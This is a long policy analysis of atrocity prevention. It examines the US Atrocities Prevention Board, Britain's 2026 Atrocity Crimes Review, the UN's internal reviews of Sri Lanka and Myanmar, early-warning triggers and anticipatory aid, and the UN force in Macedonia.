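About 500,000 people died in Syria's war between 2011 and early 2018. A board meeting on Syria in the spring of 2012 took up an enormous amount of staff time and, in Pomper's judgement, produced almost nothing useful. Senior officials were already debating nearly every day whether to arm President Bashar al-Assad's opponents, and the board, which met monthly, could not keep up. It could suggest naming perpetrators or collecting evidence for trials.

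Critics considered the Atrocities Prevention Board a failure because it had no real say over the worst atrocities of its time. That criticism is fair given what the administration had led people to expect, but it is a weaker argument against giving one office responsibility, because unclear responsibility was not the main problem in Syria. After a sarin gas attack near Damascus in August 2013, Obama prepared a military strike and then decided to ask Congress first, and everyone knew the decision was his. He had doubts about his legal authority, Russia was blocking the Security Council, and the intervention in Libya two years earlier had ended in chaos. A better-placed office could have argued with him, but it could not have removed those obstacles.

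Blinken suggested giving a board representative a seat at higher-level meetings on atrocities, and Pomper adopted the idea. Pomper also recommended funding prevention projects that the board would direct. Together these changes would have given the board more influence in cases like the Central African Republic, where it had the information months before anyone with enough authority called a meeting.

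### The Elie Wiesel Act and the later task force

An executive order of May 2016 formalized the board's structure and procedures. Congress then passed the Elie Wiesel Genocide and Atrocities Prevention Act of 2018, which President Trump signed in January 2019. The act requires the White House to report to Congress every year on the government's prevention work. The Trump administration renamed the board the Atrocity Early Warning Task Force, and under President Biden it became the Atrocity Prevention Task Force. One of the annual reports described a new framework for assessing the risk of atrocities, according to JNS's *US State Department submits annual report for atrocities prevention act*.

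The task force's status in 2025 and 2026 is unclear. Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted that the next report was due by mid-2025, but it is uncertain whether the administration delivered it, whether the task force still meets, and who, if anyone, staffs it.

More is known about the offices that supported it. The State Department's conflict bureau had served as the department's secretariat for the board. Humanity United's *U.S. Department of State Reorganization Harms U.S. Efforts to Advance Peace* reports that the department lost this bureau and calls the bureau essential for carrying out the Elie Wiesel Act. Former officials told Human Rights Watch (2025) that some work of the Office of Global Criminal Justice, which specialises in atrocity crimes, would move to a legal office with no role in making policy. On 11 July 2025 the department made final cuts of more than 1,300 staff, according to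 WOLA, a human rights group that opposed the cuts. A task force could still formally exist after these changes, but it would have fewer people to prepare its meetings and follow up its decisions.

The September 2025 text of a bill in the House of Representatives includes a section on a centre for "conflict analysis, planning, and prevention" (US House of Representatives, 2025). Another provision, which Congress.wiki reproduces, would end regular reports that the State Department already had to send to Congress. That provision might not cover the Elie Wiesel report, because the White House is responsible for submitting it, although the State Department has submitted at least one.

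### Britain's team and the 2026 review

Britain had an atrocity prevention team throughout the siege of El Fasher. Sarah Champion, who chaired the House of Commons International Development Committee, welcomed the team in PoliticsHome while the Foreign Office was still building it. She warned that it would need help from other departments, because the Foreign Office does not control borders or the supply chains that carry weapons. The Oxford University research institute ELAC (2023) criticised Britain for isolating atrocity prevention within the bureaucracy and recommended a strategy for the whole government.

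ELAC's criticism suggests that when any specialist office exists, regional desks may decide that atrocities are now the specialists' job, leaving warnings with the people least able to act on them. In July 2025 a Guardian report, reposted by the Lemkin Institute, said the British unit's "profile and funding are small".

Raymond lists the team among the officials his lab briefed on El Fasher, so it could receive warnings. But there is little sign that it could make ministers decide, since it is unclear whether they ever saw the four options on Sudan.

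On 13 October 2026 the Standing Group on Atrocity Crimes, a group of lawyers, parliamentarians and policy advisers independent of the government, published *The Atrocity Crimes Review*. The review drew on three hearings in Parliament and a public call for evidence. The group found that Britain has no national strategy on atrocity crimes, no dedicated minister, no clearly identified budget and no coherent way to ensure that warnings lead to timely action. It blamed successive governments for these failings.

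In Prospect's *Atrocities do not begin with killing*, Helena Kennedy, who chairs the group, wants one minister to have clear responsibility and a central office to coordinate departments. She wants the government to publish its criteria for choosing which countries to assess and when to update an assessment. Embassies would have a reliable way to get warnings to senior ministers, departments would record how the risks affected their decisions, and Parliament would receive regular reports. She also wants an independent advisory body with a basis in law. The National's *UK loses 'leverage' to prevent atrocities in global wars* (2026) adds that the group called for more sanctions on perpetrators and wider powers for British courts to try them.

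These proposals deal most directly with receiving warnings and forcing a decision, and less with overruling other officials, which may be the harder problem. Yasmine Ahmed of Amnesty International, a former legal adviser to the Foreign Office, told The National that the department's human rights staff are often not "key stakeholders in key political decisions". She wants atrocity prevention units to have ministers' backing and a say in government policy. Money is also getting scarcer, since Britain is cutting aid from 0.5% to 0.3% of national income.

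Reports to Parliament would give Britain a regular public account of whether a warning led to a decision, which the American board lacked under Obama. Kennedy argues that the government could provide this without revealing intelligence. Such a record might have shown who chose the least ambitious option on Sudan in 2024, and why. It would not have settled how hard to press the Emirates, because a minister below cabinet rank cannot overrule the foreign secretary or the prime minister.

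## The UN's reviews of Sri Lanka and Myanmar and the Human Rights Up Front initiative

During Sri Lanka's civil war, which ended in 2009, UN officials there had detailed evidence that thousands of civilians were dying but left most of it out of their public statements. An internal review criticised them in 2012, as an inquiry had criticised the UN over Rwanda in 1999. The UN then started Human Rights Up Front, a reform meant to change how its whole staff handled warnings. The reform had been running for more than three years when Myanmar's army drove out the Rohingya in 2017, and a second review later found several of the same faults.

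### How UN staff counted the dead in Sri Lanka

Sri Lanka's government had been fighting the Liberation Tigers of Tamil Eelam (LTTE), a separatist group, since 1983. In September 2008, as the army closed in on the LTTE's territory in the north, the government told the UN that it could no longer guarantee the safety of staff there. The UN withdrew its international staff. Hundreds of thousands of civilians remained, including local UN employees, and the LTTE prevented many of them from leaving.

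From February 2009, a small UN team in Colombo tried to count the casualties. According to a panel of experts that Secretary-General Ban Ki-moon appointed in 2010, the team started with figures from government health officials still working in the war zone. It checked them against reports from local UN and aid staff, the Red Cross and clergy, and left out any incident that it could not confirm from three sources or might have counted twice.

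That rule made the count reliable as a minimum but almost certainly too low. By 7 March the team had recorded 2,683 civilian deaths since 20 January, about 57 a day. It recorded 7,721 from August 2008 to 13 May 2009, when counting became too difficult. The panel of experts thought that as many as 40,000 civilians might have died in the last phase of the war.

### Why officials held the figures back

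According to the *Report of the Secretary-General's Internal Review Panel* (Petrie, 2012), the UN team in Colombo gave these numbers to foreign diplomats in a briefing on 9 March but did not publish them. Charles Petrie, a former UN official, led the eight-month review.

Three days later, senior officials discussed Sri Lanka at headquarters in New York. Several of them and the resident coordinator, the UN's most senior official in the country, "did not stand by the casualty numbers" and said the data were "not verified". They also questioned a plan by the UN human rights office to publish the numbers and mention possible crimes. The next day Ban's chief of staff, the UN's humanitarian chief and the resident coordinator wrote to the office urging it to cut both from its draft. Navi Pillay, the human rights chief, went ahead anyway and announced that more than 2,800 civilians might have died.

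The UN blacked out its account of the meeting before publishing Petrie's report, but the passage appears in TamilNet's *Blacked-out Portions of Charles Petrie’s Report* (2015). TamilNet is a clearly partisan Tamil news site, but its opponents also accept the passage. Sri Lanka's Ministry of Foreign Affairs cited it when rejecting the report, arguing that even senior UN officials had not believed the numbers. The officials' private caution therefore helped the government dispute the death toll three years later.

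No UN investigator could visit the places where people were dying, so officials had some reason for caution. But Petrie's panel found that the team had verified its information to a good standard. Officials had also publicly accused the LTTE of abuses based on similar evidence, while mostly avoiding mention of the government's shelling. A strict verification rule would have kept both sides' abuses out of UN statements.

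The panel's main explanation was a "culture of trade-offs". The government controlled visas and aid convoys, and many UN staff thought that criticising it would cost them access to people who needed food and medicine. Petrie knew this risk from Myanmar, where the military government expelled him as resident coordinator in 2007 after his office spoke publicly about the country's poverty.

In Sri Lanka, UN officials' silence did little to preserve humanitarian access. The last UN food convoy entered the war zone in January 2009, and after that supplies came mainly on ships escorted by the Red Cross. The government also claimed in early 2009 that fewer than 100,000 civilians were trapped, although nearly 290,000 people eventually reached its camps. Planning aid for the lower number meant sending far too little food, so UN officials who did not challenge it also failed at the humanitarian work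 their silence was meant to protect.

A government that can silence UN officials by threatening aid has a strong reason to repeat the threat. One way to avoid this is for aid staff in the country to stay quiet while officials in Geneva or New York speak out. This works only if the aid staff and their superiors leave those officials free to speak, which they did not do in March 2009.

### What member states heard

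Petrie's panel concluded that UN headquarters had told governments what it thought they wanted to hear instead of what they needed to know. Briefings focused on the humanitarian situation and the LTTE's abuses and said much less about who was responsible for the shelling. The Security Council never put the war on its formal agenda, and its members discussed it only in informal sessions.

Human Rights Watch (2012) read the review as a criticism of both UN officials and the Council, which met too late. Governments could have asked for more. Their diplomats in Colombo had seen the casualty figures, and many governments wanted the LTTE defeated. On 27 May 2009, just over a week after the war ended, the UN Human Rights Council voted 29 to 12 for a resolution that largely praised the Sri Lankan government. Pillay had published her estimate more than two months earlier, so those 29 governments could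 not credibly claim ignorance.

### Six actions and a regular meeting

Petrie called his work "a very difficult report to read", according to UN News' *UN will use internal review of activities in Sri Lanka*. Ban's staff turned its recommendations into an internal plan, the United Nations' *Rights Up Front* (2013), dated 9 July. Ban wrote to all UN staff in November and launched the initiative publicly in December. It had six actions:

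1. Teach all staff that protecting human rights is part of their job.
2. Give member states candid information about people at risk.
3. Agree one strategy for the UN's work in each country.
4. Coordinate early action at headquarters.
5. Improve the UN's analysis of human rights.
6. Build a shared system for information on serious violations.

The second responded directly to Sri Lanka. The third and fourth addressed another of the review's criticisms, which the United Nations' *Overview of Human Rights up Front* (2015) summarises as duplication, gaps, poor coordination and too little support for staff in the field.

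UNA-UK, a British charity that campaigns for the UN, describes three levels at which the initiative was supposed to work. UN staff in a country would first agree on a common analysis of the dangers. Senior staff from the political, humanitarian, development and human rights departments would then discuss it at a regional review, held quarterly at first and later monthly. They could offer the country team advice or extra staff, or pass the case up to a Senior Action Group of department and agency heads under Jan Eliasson, the Deputy Secretary-General. From there it could go to the Secretary-General, who could take it to the Security Council.

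Headquarters would therefore no longer rely solely on the resident coordinator, who might want to play down a danger. A human rights official could raise the danger at the regional review, where colleagues had their own reports. But participants in the review could not give the coordinator orders, and the UN's aid agencies have their own budgets and governing boards.

UNA-UK also reports that Ban asked senior representatives in more than 130 countries to apply the initiative, that 16,000 staff took an online course, and that the UN changed how it assessed its senior staff. The change in assessment may have mattered most, because Petrie's panel had found that some senior staff in Colombo did not think preventing the killing of civilians was their responsibility, and that headquarters had not told them otherwise.

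### Signs that conduct changed

*With Courage and Coherence* (Kurtz, 2015) found some early improvement. The UN's political and development staff worked together better, and regional directors settled more questions without waiting for their superiors. The Senior Action Group helped identify early steps in particular crises. Ban and Eliasson responded more actively as violence escalated, and their officials pressed governments to commit troops, pass sanctions and monitor elections. These changes in how officials worked do not show that fewer civilians died.

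Supporters of Human Rights Up Front most often point to South Sudan. When soldiers began killing civilians by ethnicity in the capital, Juba, in December 2013, UN peacekeepers opened the gates of their bases, and more than 200,000 people were eventually sheltering there. Attackers killed dozens inside the base at Bor in April 2014, but the bases probably saved thousands of lives.

The initiative deserves only part of the credit. The fighting in Juba started within weeks of Ban's letter to staff, before the new meetings and training existed. Peacekeepers in South Sudan already had a mandate to protect civilians, and their commanders knew what had happened at Srebrenica and in Rwanda. The letter may have made it easier for officials to take the risk, since they could expect their superiors to support them.

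### Myanmar before the expulsion

Myanmar was a harder test because UN officials had good reasons to disagree about it. The military had begun to share power in 2011, and Aung San Suu Kyi's party won the 2015 election. But the Rohingya's position got worse over the same years. After violence in Rakhine State in 2012, the authorities confined more than 100,000 of them to camps.

Gert Rosenthal, a former foreign minister of Guatemala, reviewed the UN's conduct in Myanmar between 2010 and 2018 in *A Brief and Independent Inquiry* (2019). He found two camps within the UN. One favoured quiet diplomacy, hoping that development aid and private talks would strengthen the civilian government and gradually improve life in Rakhine. The other wanted the UN to condemn abuses publicly, because private talks were not stopping them. The resident coordinator and the development staff mostly belonged to the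 first camp, and the human rights office to the second.

Both sides could point to evidence. In February 2014 the government ordered Médecins Sans Frontières, the largest provider of medical care in Rakhine, to stop work there after the charity said it had treated people wounded near a village where a massacre had reportedly taken place. This showed that speaking out could leave patients without doctors. But the government also blocked aid to northern Rakhine during army operations in October 2016 and again in August 2017, despite years of quiet diplomacy.

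Either approach might have been defensible, and combining them might have worked better, but Rosenthal criticized the UN for never choosing. He found no common strategy even at the highest level, so officials gave Myanmar's government different messages, and headquarters received conflicting accounts from the field. In 2017 the UN tried to replace the resident coordinator with a more senior official, but Myanmar's government objected. Rosenthal concluded that responsibility was collective and called the result a "systemic failure".

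He said little about which officials were responsible. Nineteen organisations had asked in March 2019 for an investigation that would lead to accountability. After the report came out, sixteen wrote to Secretary-General António Guterres again, in a letter published by Human Rights Watch (2019), that the report described a failure to "stop, mitigate, or even draw attention to" the violence.

### The two reviews compared

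| Subject | Petrie on Sri Lanka | Rosenthal on Myanmar |
|---|---|---|
| Information | The UN had good casualty data, and senior officials cast doubt on them | Headquarters received conflicting accounts from the field |
| Speaking out | Officials kept quiet about the government to protect access | Officials disagreed over whether to speak, and did both |
| Strategy | Departments worked separately, with poor coordination | No common strategy, even among the most senior officials |
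| Country team | Some leaders did not see protecting civilians as their job | Divided, under a coordinator with too little support |
| Member states | Heard too little from the UN, and did not ask for more | The Security Council gave the Secretariat too little support |
| Responsibility | Collective | Collective |

The two reviews' findings on strategy and coordination are nearly the same, although Human Rights Up Front had created meetings to improve both. Regular meetings make disagreements harder to overlook, but someone still has to settle them. Only the Secretary-General or his deputy could have chosen between the two camps on Myanmar, and by Rosenthal's account neither Ban nor Guterres imposed a strategy.

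The UN's record on candour is better. In February 2017, six months before the mass expulsion, its human rights office published a report based on interviews with more than 200 Rohingya refugees. The report stated plainly that the army had very likely committed crimes against humanity. Human Rights Up Front may deserve some of the credit, but Pillay had also defied her colleagues in 2009, before the initiative existed.

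The initiative failed in Myanmar, one of the cases it most needed to get right, where the danger was well known and the UN had years to prepare. This does not prove that the reform was useless. The regional reviews covered dozens of countries, and where they helped to prevent violence, there would have been no disaster to investigate.

### What remained after 2017

Guterres took office in January 2017 and made prevention a priority, but he did little to promote Ban's initiative by name. Damplo and Saad, in a report for the Universal Rights Group, a think tank in Geneva, found that the Secretariat gave little clear information about the initiative's status. The regional reviews continued, but many people inside and outside the UN told Damplo and Saad the initiative was dead or had changed beyond recognition.

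A separate reform in 2019 addressed a weakness that both reviews had exposed. Until then, a resident coordinator usually also ran the UN Development Programme's work in the country, which depends on the government's cooperation. The reform separated the two jobs, so coordinators no longer have a development programme of their own to protect, but they still need the government's consent to stay.

Guterres issued a "call to action" on human rights in 2020 and an Agenda for Protection in February 2024. The agenda again commits the whole UN system to protecting people from serious violations. OHCHR, the UN human rights office, reported to the General Assembly that year that a cash crisis had limited its work, particularly at country level. Its head, Volker Türk, said in December 2025 that the office had received about $90 million less than it needed that year and had lost some 300 jobs. The General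 Assembly then cut the UN's regular budget for 2026.

Governments also agreed in 2024 to strengthen coordination among the UN bodies that work on human rights. The United Nations' *Action 46(b)*, a page that tracks this promise, gives 31 December 2025 as the deadline for a first meeting of agency heads and for a working system-wide group, and lists both as "in progress". The UN was again setting up a senior group to coordinate its human rights work, twelve years after Ban launched Human Rights Up Front.

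Cuts at country level especially damage early warning. Headquarters can hold monthly reviews, but it needs people in the country to collect testimony, as the small team in Colombo did in 2009.

### The Secretariat or the member states

UN officials often reply to such criticism that they have no army and that governments decide. The initiative's official text, the United Nations' *Rights up Front* (2014), makes part of this argument by giving member states the primary responsibility for protecting their own people. It also admits that the UN has sometimes failed in its own responsibility.

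Events in Myanmar support the officials' reply. Governments had the human rights office's report in February 2017, and in March the Human Rights Council set up a fact-finding mission, which Myanmar refused to admit. On 2 September, about a week into the expulsion, Guterres wrote to the Security Council, a step secretaries-general rarely take, and on 13 September he publicly accepted the term "ethnic cleansing". The Secretariat was by then speaking clearly, but this made little difference. China opposed strong measures, and the Security Council issued only a statement, in November.

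Sri Lanka supports the same view less convincingly, because UN officials there never tried speaking with one voice. Pillay's statement did not stop the shelling, but her colleagues had tried to weaken it, so it is a poor test of what the UN could have achieved. Governments could exert some pressure, and on 27 April 2009, amid appeals from abroad, Sri Lanka announced that its forces would stop using heavy weapons. The shelling continued, and the UN could have shown that the promise was false by publishing its casualty data each week.

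The Secretariat was at fault for withholding information and leaving its internal disputes unresolved, since it controlled both. The evidence that speaking openly would have saved many people is much weaker, because the governments with power over Sri Lanka and Myanmar mostly knew enough and had other priorities. But the UN's silence made their inaction easier to defend. Guterres and Türk warned publicly about El Obeid in 2026, so governments could not use UN silence as an excuse, but the response was still mostly statements and investigations.

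## Linking warnings to prepared responses and decision points

When senior UN officials warned about El Obeid, no rule required any government to make a decision in response. One proposed remedy is for governments to agree before a crisis which warning signs will require which decisions. These agreed signs are called triggers. When one occurs, a named person must state a decision or act.

George and Holl made a version of this proposal in 1997. Monnier and colleagues make it again, calling for "clear thresholds for action" and protocols that several agencies share. The United Nations' *Sustained implementation of the responsibility to protect* (2026) also recommends tracking "potential triggers", but it uses the term for events that could set off atrocities. A government could track those events and still have no rule for what to do when one occurs.

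Campbell and Meier (2007), in *Deciding to Prevent Violent Conflict*, blame the UN's warning-response gap on warning systems that never fitted how the organisation makes decisions. Academics far from those decisions designed most of the systems, while diplomats and Security Council members relied on their own ministries and contacts. Campbell and Meier therefore start with the decision and work backwards to the warning it requires.

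### Readiness that rises with the warning

In George and Holl's graded system, officials raise their readiness in steps as a warning becomes more urgent, much as armed forces move through levels of alert. Many early steps require so little that a weak warning justifies them, but leaders who wait for certainty treat a response as one large decision.

Suppose a measure costs C and would avert a fraction r of the harm H that mass violence would do. If the violence has probability p, the measure is worth taking when

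p > C / (r × H)

If the harm is valued at $10 billion, spending $1 million to avert 1% of it is worthwhile once the risk exceeds 1%. Spending $200 million to avert 10% of it is worthwhile only above 20%. A government that follows this rule should expect to take many cheap steps in cases where no violence follows.

Campbell and Meier think a warning is unlikely to compel a decision-maker unless it comes with a probability based on past cases and a very high success rate. They knew of no system that could offer both. A response that escalates in steps needs that much confidence only for the expensive ones.

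George and Holl list eleven uses for a warning, from collecting more information to mediation. The easiest are steps a government can take on its own, such as asking an embassy for more reporting or drawing up contingency plans. Consulting allies and sending private messages to the parties are riskier, because other governments may object or leak what was said. Mediation can occupy senior people for months and ties a government's reputation to the outcome.

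One way to use a warning with few resources is "decision rehearsal", in which leaders work through the choice they would face if the warning came true, while there is still time to find out what each option requires. Rehearsing Raymond's brigade proposal for El Fasher, for example, would have revealed its logistical and legal requirements months before anyone had to meet them. This kind of preparation let American officials move quickly in the Central African Republic in December 2013, but no trigger had obliged their superiors to meet sooner.

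### How strongly a sign binds officials

A *meeting trigger* requires named officials to meet by a set date. A *choice trigger* requires a leader to pick one of several prepared options, or to reject them all and record why. An *automatic trigger* releases money or starts an action without a further decision. *EW-EA for Increased Resilience of Livelihoods in the IGAD Region*, a summary on early warning in eastern Africa, similarly notes that a trigger may lead to either a closer assessment or a response.

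Ambiguous signs are enough to justify a meeting, since an unnecessary meeting takes only a few hours. Automatic triggers require a sign that people can measure reliably and an action that does little harm if the forecast is wrong, so they should not be used to send troops.

The table gives an invented example of how a foreign government with aid money but no soldiers in the region might plan for a besieged city.

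| Sign | Type and deadline | Owner | Prepared option |
|---|---|---|---|
| An armed group closes half the roads into the city | Meeting within 7 days | Head of the atrocity prevention team | Buy satellite images; draft sanctions and a public warning |
| No food convoy enters for 14 days, or shells hit a displacement camp | Choice within 72 hours | Foreign minister | Issue the warning, impose the sanctions, or refuse in writing |
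| Attackers start building a barrier around the city | Automatic, within 24 hours | Manager of the aid fund | Pay for transport, food and medical care along the routes out |
| Attackers break through the outer defences | Choice within 12 hours | Head of government | Threaten the attackers' backers with set penalties, seek safe passage for civilians, or refuse in writing |

Aid records or satellite images could confirm most of these signs, so officials would not have to agree on what the attackers intend. Each trigger also works by itself, in case an assault begins before the barrier is built.

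The automatic payment would have gone out when the RSF began building earth walls around El Fasher, about five months before the city fell. This test is easy in hindsight, because anyone writing triggers now knows the walls mattered. Stopped food convoys are a better sign for the next siege, since every besieged city needs food.

### Military plans

Armed forces already plan this way. American planners mark "decision points", the moments when a commander will probably have to choose, then list what the commander must know by then and assign someone to find out.

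In 2010 Sarah Sewall and two colleagues applied military planning to stopping mass killing in *Mass Atrocity Response Operations*, a handbook from Harvard's Carr Center and a US Army institute. It sets out seven approaches, including securing an area, separating perpetrators from victims, setting up safe areas and defeating the perpetrators. A staff that has compared these in advance can tell a president sooner what each would need, but this preparation does not ensure that the president will ask.

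### Aid money released on a forecast

Automatic triggers are most common in disaster relief, where aid workers call the practice anticipatory action. Each scheme run by the UN's Central Emergency Response Fund (CERF) has an agreed trigger, planned activities, money set aside in advance and a way of learning from the result. According to CERF (2025), the UN's Emergency Relief Coordinator endorses each scheme beforehand, so a senior official still makes the decision. ReliefWeb reports that in early 2025 the fund released money for Tropical Cyclone Jude 13 minutes after receiving the request, before the cyclone reached Mozambique.

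Organisations activated anticipatory action schemes 146 times in 54 countries in 2025, according to Anticipation Hub's *Anticipatory action reached 9.6 million people in 2025* (2026). They released almost $120 million, or about $12.50 for each person reached. These figures don't measure how much suffering the early funding prevented.

Anticipatory action received less than 1% of international humanitarian aid in 2023, according to Development Initiatives' *Falling short?*, although about a fifth of humanitarian responses between 2014 and 2017 dealt with foreseeable crises. Germany has been one of the main political supporters of anticipatory action. Gaus, Steets and Kröner (2026) reviewed the German foreign ministry's spending in this area in *Evaluation of GFFO funding on Anticipatory Action*. Their research institute, GPPi, reports that they found the spending broadly coherent but saw gaps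 between the work of developing schemes and the money for activating them once a trigger is met.

Only a small fraction of the 262 anticipatory action schemes active in 2025 dealt with conflict, according to Anticipation Hub's *From signals to systems*. Howson, in *Rethinking anticipatory action in conflict situations*, argues that fixed triggers suit storms better than wars because wars lack consistent indicators, and that insisting on fixed triggers in wars can mean missing the time to act.

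Howson prefers the Start Fund, which belongs to a network of aid organisations. The network's members raise an alert, and a committee decides within 72 hours whether it knows enough to justify acting. If the crisis does not develop, agencies can return unspent money. This process resembles a choice trigger with a short deadline, except that the members judge the sign case by case. Howson concedes that information gaps and bias can affect those judgements.

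The Danish Refugee Council uses a statistical model to forecast which districts will see an unusually large rise in displacement. Residents of those districts then report signs that have preceded violence before, such as disrupted markets or more fighters on the roads. In *Preventing climate-change related conflict*, Hirblinger (2026) similarly argues for pairing artificial intelligence with local knowledge, since software alone will not close the warning-response gap.

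In the council's study of eight countries, households moved relatives and belongings in response to warning signs they saw themselves, long before aid arrived. Those with few resources sold assets, borrowed or ate less. Providing money early could therefore give people in danger better choices, even if nobody restrains the attackers.

Donors and aid workers who met in Nairobi in May 2026 concluded that the remaining obstacle was institutional rather than technical. Many of them run or fund these programmes, so they have reason to be optimistic about the technology. But the speed of the cyclone payment does suggest that organisations can act fast when they settle funding and authority in advance.

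### Regional early warning systems

African regional organisations have tried to join warning and response inside one institution. The Intergovernmental Authority on Development (IGAD), a bloc of states in and around the Horn of Africa, set up its Conflict Early Warning and Response Mechanism, CEWARN, in 2002. It began with cross-border cattle raids, which governments could discuss without making serious accusations against each other.

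Local people supply much of the information. ACCORD's *CEWARN's Strategy Framework and Civil Society Partnership* explains that civil society reporters can pick up local developments that media monitoring misses, help verify incidents, and help carry out the response.

CEWARN has a Rapid Response Fund, but its *RRF Project documents* include calls for proposals and application forms. Money that requires an application arrives later than money released by a trigger, though reviewing applications lets the fund reject bad projects. According to a review published by GSDRC, a development research service, CEWARN has made real progress since 2002, but turning warnings into rapid responses remains one of its main difficulties.

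The Economic Community of West African States (ECOWAS) has its own warning network and has also set deadlines backed by the threat of force. After President Yahya Jammeh of the Gambia lost an election in December 2016 and refused to leave, the bloc told him to go by the end of his term on 19 January. Troops crossed the border that day, and he left two days later. In July 2023 ECOWAS gave the leaders of a coup in Niger one week to restore the president, but it sent no troops when the deadline passed.

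Senegal surrounds the Gambia by land and has a far stronger army. Niger is vast, and two neighbouring military governments promised to fight on its side. The deadline in Niger failed because ECOWAS announced it before settling whether its members would use force. In both cases the warning sign was also unmistakable, which is rarely true of preparations for a massacre.

The African Union (AU) came closest to setting a trigger for responding to atrocities in Burundi. On 17 December 2015, after a wave of killings in the capital, its Peace and Security Council authorised a force of 5,000 and gave the government 96 hours to accept it. If the government refused, the Council would ask Africa's heads of state to consider imposing the force. Burundi refused, and in January the heads of state chose to send a delegation instead. The plan had a deadline and a prepared option, but the heads of state,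 who had the final say, had not agreed to it in advance.

*Conflict Early Warning and Response Mechanisms* (2009), by Herbert Wulf and Tobias Debiel, compares five regional organisations, including IGAD, ECOWAS and the AU. It attributes much of the failure to use warnings to weak capacity for response and to member governments that guard their sovereignty. Presidents may hesitate to approve sending a force into a neighbouring country if the same rule could later apply to them. *Africa's atrocity prevention gap*, an opinion piece in Graphic Online, claims that every major atrocity in Africa over the past decade was predicted. That claim is made in hindsight, but it is consistent with Wulf and Debiel's view that more forecasting alone will not help much.

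### Avoiding the assessment

Officials can avoid a trigger by never establishing that its condition has been met. In 2013, US law barred most aid to a government whose elected leader had been deposed in a military coup. When Egypt's army removed President Mohamed Morsi that July, the Obama administration said the law did not require it to determine whether a coup had taken place, and it made no determination. Neglect can have the same effect, as with Britain's Sudan assessment, which has reportedly not been updated since 2019.

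Governments can guard against this by holding the meeting on a fixed date, even if the assessment is not ready. They can also choose warning signs that outsiders can check, such as whether a food convoy has arrived, rather than ones a minister may dispute for months, such as whether a militia intends genocide. Neither safeguard can stop a leader from openly breaking the rule, though the leader would then have to defend that choice.

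### Telling perpetrators what is tolerated

If a government announces that it will act after 1,000 deaths, an armed group may conclude that it can safely kill 900. It may also switch to a method the threshold does not cover, such as starvation.

Triggers that only require a meeting largely avoid this problem, because a promise to meet reveals little about what the government will tolerate. For stronger triggers, a government could publish who is responsible and the deadlines, but show the exact signs only to a parliamentary committee, in confidence. But a secret threshold deters nobody, and the public cannot tell when officials have ignored it.

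### The Syrian threshold of 2012

A threshold can also commit a leader to an option that looks bad once the threshold is crossed. On 20 August 2012, Obama told reporters that "a whole bunch of chemical weapons moving around or being utilized" in Syria would cross a red line and change his calculus. He did not say what he would do in response, or how soon.

In June 2013 the White House concluded that Syrian forces had used sarin on a small scale, and it promised the opposition more support. On 21 August a much larger sarin attack near Damascus killed more than 1,400 people by the American count, though other governments' estimates were lower. Obama prepared air strikes, but the British parliament voted against joining them. He then asked Congress to authorize the strikes, and it seemed likely to refuse as well.

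Russia then proposed that Syria give up its chemical weapons. By June 2014 Syria had shipped out its declared stockpile of about 1,300 tonnes, which bombing could not have destroyed safely. But it had not declared everything, and in April 2017 a sarin attack killed more than 80 people in the town of Khan Shaykhun.

Critics say that Obama damaged American credibility by drawing a red line against chemical weapons in August 2012 and not enforcing it. His statement may also have suggested that other weapons, which killed far more Syrians, were acceptable. However, Assad's forces were already shelling and bombing cities before the statement, so it cannot have started those attacks.

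Obama's 2012 red line on chemical weapons in Syria is a poor model for a trigger because it named a warning sign without a deadline or any prepared options. With no options specified, observers assumed it meant a military strike. A choice trigger would have committed Obama only to decide how to respond by a set date and give his reasons. If officials had rehearsed that decision in the autumn of 2012, they could have asked whether he needed approval from Congress and whether Britain would join, a year before both questions became urgent.

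The freedom to choose among responses makes a threat less frightening. Syria agreed to surrender its declared chemical weapons only when an American strike looked possible, and a promise to choose among options might not have persuaded it.

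## Macedonia and Kenya: cases in which preventive action followed warning

Researchers who study only massacres cannot tell which mistakes mattered, because governments may have made the same mistakes in places that stayed peaceful. Advocates of prevention often cite Macedonia in 1992 and Kenya in 2008 as successes. In Macedonia, UN troops arrived before any fighting began. In Kenya, few people acted on warnings before the election, but African and Western governments moved quickly once the killing began.

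### Peacekeepers before a war

Macedonia left Yugoslavia in 1991 without a war, and the Yugoslav army withdrew peacefully the following spring. But war broke out in Croatia and Bosnia, and diplomats feared that it would spread to Kosovo, the mostly Albanian province of Serbia on Macedonia's northern border. Fighting there could drive refugees and armed men into Macedonia, where more than a fifth of the population was Albanian. In the worst case, Albania, Bulgaria, Greece and Turkey might join a wider war.

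On 11 November 1992, President Kiro Gligorov of Macedonia asked the UN for observers. The Security Council approved a force on 11 December in resolution 795. The United Nations (1999) calls it the first UN peacekeeping mission with a preventive mandate. It had up to 700 soldiers, 35 military observers and 26 police monitors. They were to watch the borders with Albania and Serbia, report threats and make the country safer by being there.

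Seven hundred lightly armed soldiers could not have stopped an invasion, but an attacker would have had to fire openly on UN troops, about 300 of whom were American from mid-1993. The mission's civilian staff also encouraged talks between Macedonian and Albanian politicians. The force cost about $50 million in the year to June 1997.

The case that the UN force in Macedonia prevented a war is weak. The UN told the Security Council in November 1995 that the mission had achieved its main aim because the war had not spread, but there are other explanations for that. Belgrade had let Macedonia secede before any UN soldier arrived, and it was already supporting a costly war in Bosnia. War did not break out in Kosovo, the most likely source of trouble, until 1998. The force may have deterred smaller clashes on the border, which the two countries had never fully marked out.

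### The Chinese veto and the conflict of 2001

In January 1999, Macedonia established diplomatic relations with Taiwan, which China regards as part of its territory. Diplomats believed that Taiwan had offered more than $1 billion in aid in return, according to Inter Press Service. China had warned that it might block the UN force. The threat was credible because in 1997 China had blocked military observers for Guatemala, which also had ties to Taiwan, before relenting ten days later (Los Angeles Times, 1999).

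On 25 February, China vetoed a six-month extension that thirteen of the Council's fifteen members supported. Its representative argued that Macedonia was stable, that the mission had met its goals, and that Africa needed the money more. He did not mention Taiwan. The United Nations' *Draft Resolution Supported by 13 Members; China Votes Against; Russian Federation Abstains* (1999) records that Argentina drew the opposite conclusion from the same calm, calling it "clear proof" that the force was working. Neither inference is sound, because peace alone is weak evidence for either conclusion.

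The veto closed the mission for reasons that had nothing to do with the Balkan conflict, as The Washington Times (2001) noted. Peacekeepers are usually withdrawn when a danger has passed, which makes it hard to learn what difference they made, so this closure might have provided a test of their effect. But a month after the veto, NATO began bombing Serbia, and more than 300,000 refugees from Kosovo entered Macedonia. Thousands of NATO troops were also stationed there. With so many changes at once, the effect of the UN's departure can't be isolated.

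Macedonia had no fighting of its own during the Kosovo war. In early 2001, the National Liberation Army, an ethnic Albanian rebel group, began attacking police and soldiers near the Kosovo border. It said it was fighting for equal rights for Albanians. The conflict spread to the edges of Tetovo and Skopje, killed perhaps 150 to 250 people and drove well over 100,000 from their homes.

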